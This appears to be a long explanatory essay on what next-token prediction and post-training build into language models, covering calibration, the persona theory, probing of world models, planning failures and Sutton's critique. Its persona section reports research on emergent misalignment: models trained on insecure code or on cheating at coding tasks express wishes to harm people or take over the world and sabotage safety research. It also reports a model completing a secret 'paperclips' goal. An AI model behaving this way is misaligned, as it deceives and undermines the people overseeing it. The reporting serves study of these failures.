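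That 2023 result concerns one model and the probabilities of single letters. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the question to free-form answers. They sampled repeatedly from a model and measured its confidence by how often the samples agreed in meaning. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, but reinforcement learning on instructions and step-by-step reasoning before answering each systematically broke the calibration. The theory of log loss would roughly predict this, since rewards for good responses don't usually favour accurate probabilities.

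A coin flip makes an unusually clear test because everybody knows the right probability is 50%. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

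The researchers varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails, for 50 prompts in all. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome with the more acceptable task, while its base model typically stayed around 50%. If the bias came from stories in which coin flips tend to avoid terrible outcomes, the base model should have shown it too. Post-training therefore made the model worse at predicting a coin flip in the user's part of the text, which post-training doesn't normally teach a model to write.

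### Many characters, one assistant

The persona selection model is a proposed explanation for results like these. According to Marks and colleagues, who credit the idea to many earlier writers, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate the people and fictional characters that appear in text. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

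Representing characters helps a model predict text. In one story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can better predict how such a story continues if it keeps track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants.

In its strictest form, the theory treats each training example as evidence about who is writing. If $h$ is a possible kind of writer, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response in the training data, then

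$$P(h\mid x,y)\propto P(h)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on prompts that ask for ordinary code, paired with responses that contain insecure code. The table uses invented numbers to show how two such examples would change the probabilities of three kinds of writer.

| Writer | At first | Chance of writing insecure code | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
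| Careful | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

The theory predicts that training on insecure code should also affect unrelated answers, because a malicious writer would do harm in other ways too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

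The formula also predicts a way to prevent this shift. If the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, and all three writers would comply equally often, the examples give no information about which writer produced them, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, and that explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this.

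Real models change less than the table implies. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied three models with emergent misalignment, which gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 12.6% of open-ended questions. With thousands of examples, the calculation in the table would reach near certainty. Marks and colleagues also think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

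### Evidence for the persona account

Some of the behavioural evidence comes from mistakes that would be odd in a system built from scratch as an assistant. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward either response, but both are ordinary things for a human character to write.

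In another test, the researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which were about not revealing a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", the stock example in stories about AI takeover. This is weak evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the opening words required one. It is better evidence of where the answer came from, which was almost certainly fiction about AI.

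Training on descriptions of an assistant can change how a model answers questions, just as training on demonstrations can. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of this. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more descriptions of harmful AI behaviour to pretraining data made the resulting assistant more harmful, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it better.

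The internal evidence comes from features and directions that exist before post-training. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active in emergent misalignment, and adjusting this feature strengthened or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

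Marks and colleagues point out that researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this kind of evidence by making inherited features seem more common than they are. They attribute errors that don't resemble any character's behaviour, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to limits in the model's ability to simulate the character. That is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to test, since one can explain away a good deal of strange behaviour as poor simulation.

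The choice of a character also does not determine how a model produces a given answer. In an example from the paper, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could give the same answers by switching to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up.

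Anthropic says it is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure whether it is complete or will stay accurate. Post-training might give a model goals that belong to no simulated character. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human text, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. As developers do more post-training, assistants may depend less on characters learned in pretraining.

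### Whether a role changes what a model represents as true

If fine-tuning can select a character, it might also give the model that character's beliefs about the world. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic people from past eras. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements that the person probably believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

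One test used a probe to estimate from the model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In the other, the false claim was inserted into the model's own earlier reply, and the model was then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model was also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning.

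| Fine-tuning | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row shows ordinary supervised training on questions and answers. The trained models adopted the right identity in 98.4% of responses, but they mostly gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. In 64.9% of cases, the same models defended true statements that the character would have accepted, so a general habit of backing down doesn't fully explain the result. Training on answers changed what the models wrote but had little effect on what they represented as true.

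Open Character Training goes further by training the model toward a written description of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions written in character. The resulting models also denied modern truths more often than before. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful answers apparently shifted the model's representation of truth more than this procedure for instilling a character did. The comparison is loose because the emergent misalignment figures concern different falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

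The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and its scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend (correlation 0.21). The experiment also started from a model that had already been post-trained, so it shows what happens when developers add a role to an assistant. Turning a base model into an assistant could change the model more deeply.

### What a lower pretraining loss buys

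All of this depends on how good the base model is, and pretraining loss is the usual measure of that. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. He reports it as log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. The middle column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean probability the model gave the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

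| Loss | Probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 44% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The differences in loss are small compared with the differences in ability. This may be partly because most tokens are easy to predict, so progress on the hard ones barely changes the average. Suppose a model can predict one token in twenty only by working something out, and a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 50%. The average loss then falls by $\ln(50)/20$, or about 0.20, which is most of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at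 which loss.

Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the research group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation.

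Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so a better model can have the same loss as an older one. Mowshowitz also notes that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the match between loss and mathematical ability doesn't prove that one caused the other. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

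The best evidence on how much post-training adds comes from models with nearly equal pretraining loss. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the OpenAI figures with an internal Anthropic capability index. The numbers below are from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
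|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o, although the base models of all three predict text almost equally well. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are almost identical, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

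Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, but describes post-training as eliciting abilities already latent in the base model. Kaplan's figures can't refute that, because they measure what the finished models do, not what their base models could have done with the right prompt or many more attempts. They do show that pretraining loss poorly predicts a finished model's ability when developers put very different amounts of work into the later stages of training.

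## What next-token prediction builds inside a model

Loss and test scores measure a model's output, and very different internal computations can produce the same output. A model that predicts moves in a game might track the pieces, or it might rely on many patterns of which move tends to follow which. To find out which computation a model uses, researchers have mostly trained small models on sequences from a source they understand completely, such as a board game or a street map. They can then compare the model's internal activations with the true state of the board or the map. An internal representation of whatever produced the sequences is often called a world model.

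### Reading and editing activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe, researchers run many sequences through a finished model, record the activations at one layer, and pair each record with a fact they already know, such as whether a certain square holds a black disc. They train a small classifier on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations $x$:

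$$p=\text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $W$ holds the fitted weights, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities for, say, black, white and empty. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can compute more by itself.

A high score can mislead in several ways. A powerful probe may work out the fact itself from a record of the input. Even a network with random parameters passes on some of its input, so a probe on it can beat guessing. The fact may also be easy to predict without the computation that interests the researcher. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

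$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

In one of Garg's tests, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the drop did not show that the model's representation had become worse. The ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Garg also rechecked four influential probing studies of language models and found that some of their claims hold, while the input text alone largely explains others.

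Even a score near the maximum doesn't show that the model uses the information, because later layers may not depend on it. To test whether they do, researchers pause the computation partway, change the activations so that they represent a different fact, and run the remaining layers. If the model uses the information, its output should change to fit the new fact.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

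In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and the researchers gave it no rules or board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of new positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still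 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read the colour of each square. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe performs only slightly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it isn't reconstructing the board by itself. Training must have created something like a representation of the board in the activations.

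Li and colleagues made the edits by using the probe to find a change in the activations that would switch one disc's colour. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. In positions that no legal game can reach, the edit lowered the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains such a position, so the model must have been combining information about individual squares.

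Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the model represents the board more simply than the first probes suggested. It represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, a linear probe for colours was right 75% of the time, while one for mine, yours and empty was right 99.6% of the time. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner in the model's representation, with an average of 0.10 errors. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the wrong variable.

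The model can also find legal moves without first computing the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough.

Later studies repeated the main result with other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven kinds of language model, with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that in models trained on several versions of the game at once, edits based on the classic rules worked about as well on one variant's boards.

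*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports less favourable results. In its models, the changes to the activations that most affected the board read by the probe had almost no effect on the predicted move, and the probe's board was more accurate than the predicted move. A board that a probe can read may therefore have little influence on a model's output, so researchers have to repeat the edit test for each new model.

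### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model knows the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

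They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether, after each sequence, the model allows the continuations that are possible only from that sequence's state.

The researchers applied these tests to taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". They trained one model on the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random routes. In a further test, they sometimes replaced a model's turn with a random legal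 one, as might happen when a road is closed.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest, lengths varied | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score (best is 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (best is 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
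| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. It also passed the older tests of whether a model tracks its location, since its turns were legal and a probe could usually read its location. But it rarely completed a trip when one turn in ten was replaced.

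The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the third model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes can't be explained as random errors added to an accurate map.

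The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. The second model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the first and did no better after detours. Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, and few of them reach the same corner in different ways, so a model trained on them gains little from learning that different routes can lead to the same corner. Random routes contain many more examples of both.

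Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the two Othello models of Li and colleagues. The model trained on random games passed both tests and still worked when its moves were replaced with others. The model trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as its moves were replaced. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, since there were fewer than 150,000 championship games.

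Longer training helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a next-token model on the random routes for six passes instead of one, because performance hadn't settled after a single pass. Its compression score was 0.65, and it completed 85% of trips when three-quarters of the turns were replaced. The original model apparently hadn't trained for long enough, but six passes still didn't produce a fully consistent map.

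### Squares that don't affect the next move

Next-token prediction can also produce a model that leaves out parts of the world that don't affect the next token. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models trained on Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The output boards often had mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board, so the models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

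*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why a model learns about the other squares even though the loss on the next move gives it no direct reason to. Computations at later positions can use earlier activations, so the loss on later moves also trains the model to prepare information in advance, which the paper calls pre-caching. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns for positions where a square matters also runs at positions where that square doesn't matter.

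Researchers measured how strongly each source of training signal pushed the model toward representing a given board square. The combined push was between 12 and 19 in their units for squares that affect the next move, and between 4 and 10 for other squares. Next-token prediction can thus teach a model more than it needs to predict the next token, but it teaches immediately useful information better.

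### Orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a natural test of what a model learns from next-token prediction. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

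The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the model predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law each time.

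Part of this test requires information that the orbits barely contain. The force on a small planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, because a heavier planet is pulled harder and is also harder to deflect. In Garg's terms, the ceiling for predicting force from positions is therefore below 1. But this doesn't explain the formulas that leave out distance, or the poor results in our own solar system, where the fine-tuning data could reveal each planet's mass.

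*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens, each of which stands for an interval of coordinate values. Each interval's internal representation starts out random, so the model has to learn from training that neighbouring intervals are close together. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly ($R^2 = 0.86$). Without accurate positions, the model can't calculate the distances it needs to work out forces.

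Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the models could use.

| Positions available | Probe for force | Probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, much as Kepler would have. With two, it can't see enough of the orbit to do this well. It can still predict the next position $\mathbf r_{t+1}$ from a standard approximation to Newton's laws:

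$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the acceleration is the only difficult part. Limiting the context makes the force necessary for prediction.

The model with the longer context also made smaller prediction errors, so lower loss was associated with the ellipse. A developer who chose between the two models by loss would have picked the one with the poorer representation of force. The experiment was simpler than the original because gravity had the same strength in every orbit. It also used probes but did not edit activations, so it shows that the force can be read from the model's activations but not how the model uses it.

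### A first step that training doesn't teach

The models in the taxi and orbit studies at least predicted their training sequences well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task in which next-token training fails even on new examples of the same kind. Several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and only one ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of links, and has to write out the path that reaches the goal.

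Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the two paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The correct answer is "7, 5, 1, 8". During training, the model predicts each node after receiving the correct nodes before it, which is called teacher forcing.

| Correct nodes supplied | Target | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 to 1 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the link that starts at 5 |
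| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the link that starts at 1 |

Only the first choice requires planning. The later nodes follow from a simple rule that the model learns quickly. The loss on those nodes then falls close to zero, and training on them no longer helps the model learn to trace the path backwards.

That leaves the node after the start as the only source of information about how to plan. The loss on that node improves only when the model gets every step of the backward trace right. If there are ten candidate operations for each of three steps, the model has to find one combination out of 1,000, with no sign of progress until it does. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path.

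Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and the non-transformer Mamba, on 200,000 examples. All fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five, no better than chance. To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

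This differs from the common objection that small errors accumulate in generated text. A model with a 1% chance of error per token will make at least one error in 87% of 200-token answers, but software might catch the error and try again. In the path task, however, the model never learns which first step is right.

Supervised fine-tuning on long answers can create the same shortcut, so the failure isn't specific to training on found text. The graph is effectively a question and the path is its reference answer, and the loss covers only the answer, as in supervised fine-tuning.

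### How deep a plan a model can find

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node on the correct path. This left no later nodes to predict, but the model still had to find the whole backward trace at once. A small transformer trained from scratch did better than chance on problems that needed up to three steps, but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt and with written reasoning turned off, reached seven.

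Models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Those trained directly on six-step problems never did better than chance, but some trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that small transformers learned at least 15 steps when the training data mixed easy and hard problems. A model can learn a short trace from the easy problems and then extend it. As with the taxi routes, more varied data made the general method easier to learn.

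Writing out the steps helped even more. Models trained to write the backward trace before answering solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Each written node gives the model a simple target, so it doesn't have to discover the whole procedure from one answer.

### Changing what the model has to predict

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two other fixes. One was to reverse the answer, so that the model starts at the goal and works back. This makes every step easy, and even models trained from scratch then solved the task, but a developer has to know in advance which order is easier. The other was to replace the correct earlier nodes with uninformative tokens, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that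 the second method didn't work consistently.

A less drastic change is multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several future tokens from the same position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two paths of five nodes. They analysed a small version of the task in which the token after next is the goal. Predicting it trains the model's first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then look for the node that links to it. The extra predictions are needed only in training, since the finished model still writes one token at a time.

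Multi-token prediction can help even when there is no shortcut to remove. Huang and colleagues also used graphs that branch at every node, so the earlier nodes never determine the next one. With enough data, ordinary next-token models learned to plan on these graphs, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On a set of logic problems that require finding values for several variables at once, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead.

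Teoh and colleagues instead trained the model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The model can do this well only if its current state summarises everything about the past that matters for the future, which next-token loss alone doesn't require. The method solved nearly all path problems, including those on seven-path graphs, where multi-token prediction fell short. On the taxi data, it raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of trips completed despite detours from 85% to 95%. Like next-token prediction, these methods are self-supervised.

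The benefit on ordinary language was much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version of their method averaged 59.2% on standard tests, compared with 58.8% for next-token prediction. It was also slightly worse at predicting the next token. The gain may have been small because the tests require little planning, or because ordinary text already provides enough easy cases for a model to learn from.

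There is some evidence that language models learn from text to look ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model writing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, features for rhyme words that could end the second line are already active, and they influence the words that lead up to the rhyme.

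## Whether predicting what a person would say is learning

The best-known argument that language models don't really learn comes from Richard Sutton, who developed many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Sutton made it in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview for Patel's podcast. In outline, it runs:

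1. A language model learns to predict what a person would say. It doesn't learn to predict what will happen, and in particular what will follow from its own actions.
2. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say. Predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.
3. Once a model is in use, an unexpected event doesn't change it, so it has no real expectations about what will happen.
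4. A language model therefore imitates people and does not learn from experience.

Sutton uses "experience" to mean the stream of sensations, actions and rewards that an animal or machine has over its lifetime. In his view, knowledge is about which events in that stream follow which, and what will happen after a given action, so the learner can always check it against what happens next.

The objection applies to supervised question-answering training too. Sutton says that animals never learn by supervised learning, because nothing in nature gives them examples of the right behaviour. Infants instead wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens. He regards school as a special human case and points out that squirrels learn all about the world without it. The answers used in question-answering training are only examples of what to say, so by this standard they are no closer to experience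 than a web page is.

In July 2026, Sutton announced Oak Lab, a company he co-founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The company hopes to one day run such an agent on just 20 watts, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). In another interview that year, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, but said language is only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

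### Predicting text and predicting events

Patel objected that next-token prediction already consists of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say rather than how the world responds.

That is true of a model that is writing. In pretraining, however, the text already exists, and the next token is the same whatever the model predicts. Sutton relies on this a moment later, when arguing that prediction isn't a goal because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. So during pretraining each token is an observation, and it can prove the model wrong. The size of the correction depends on the size of the error. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token $a$ in the vocabulary. If the actual token is $x$, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for $a$ is

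$$p(a)-\mathbb{1}[a=x]$$

Training pushes up the actual token's score with a strength of 0.01 if the model gave that token a probability of 99%, and 0.99 if the model gave it 1%. This looks a lot like the prediction learning that Sutton counts among the basic learning processes of animals.

Much of what people write also depends on events they don't control, so the first premise is false if read literally. A web page may list daily temperatures, football results or the output of a program, and a model that predicts these lines well has to do more than guess opinions. The planetary model of Vafa and colleagues predicted planets' positions, and Othello-GPT learned to track the board from lists of moves.

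A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Sutton uses the word "model" only for something that predicts the consequences of actions. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese report on a talk in July 2026, gives his example of a question that a model should answer: "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Written records can mislead a predictor on such questions, because people choose their actions for reasons. For example, if a hospital mostly gives a drug to its sickest patients, its records can make a helpful drug look harmful.

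| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seriously ill patients | 45 of 90 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 100 mildly ill patients | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All patients | 54 of 100 (54%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

The drug helps both groups. But if the records include only the drug and the outcome, the best predictor of those records assigns treated patients a lower chance of recovery than untreated patients. An agent that could give the drug to a random half of each group would see 70% of patients recover with it and 55% without it.

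Text can supply the missing information. The records might include how ill each patient was, or the training data might include a report of a randomised trial, where somebody else has already done the experiment. A text predictor can learn the effects of actions that people have discovered and written down, but it can't try an action that nobody has tried. Sutton and Javed think this matters a great deal because of what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. No training set can cover the habits of one particular client or the wear in one robot's motors.

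Sutton also calls synthetic data a big mistake, for the same reason. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Before the drone could learn from simulated data, someone would have to understand echo navigation well enough to write the simulator. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers for Sequoia Capital, replied that some self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should make and correct its own. His argument is about the work people must do and how well the approach scales, and it doesn't show that a model learns nothing from a simulator people have made.

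### Whether there is a right thing to say

Sutton's second premise is largely correct about pretraining. If most writers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss does not favor the correct answer, Canberra.

In 2025, Sutton also concluded from this that a model can't have prior knowledge without a definition of what is true, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth. He was replying to Patel, who had suggested that pretraining gives a model a useful prior, a reasonable starting point that lets it get some answers right, so that later training has successes to reinforce. But a system can acquire information before anyone defines a goal for it. The best predictor of the Australian pages still assigns Canberra a probability of 35%, far more than it assigns a random word, and training that rewards correct answers can build on that. The reinforcement learning experiments support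 this, since much of the improvement came from increasing the frequency of solutions that the base model already found occasionally.

Sutton took a milder position in the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. He said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it and learning should go together, though in practice researchers who valued one had tended to neglect the other. Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards.

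Reinforcement learning gives a language model something closer to a goal. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) illustrates this with two chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would make, while the other has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor. Reinforcement learning similarly trains a language model to succeed rather than to match a text. The second chess system is an idealisation, and real training explores only a tiny fraction of possible attempts.

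When Patel raised the gold-medal results of language models at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But Sutton considers mathematics a special case, because working out the consequences of given assumptions is computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

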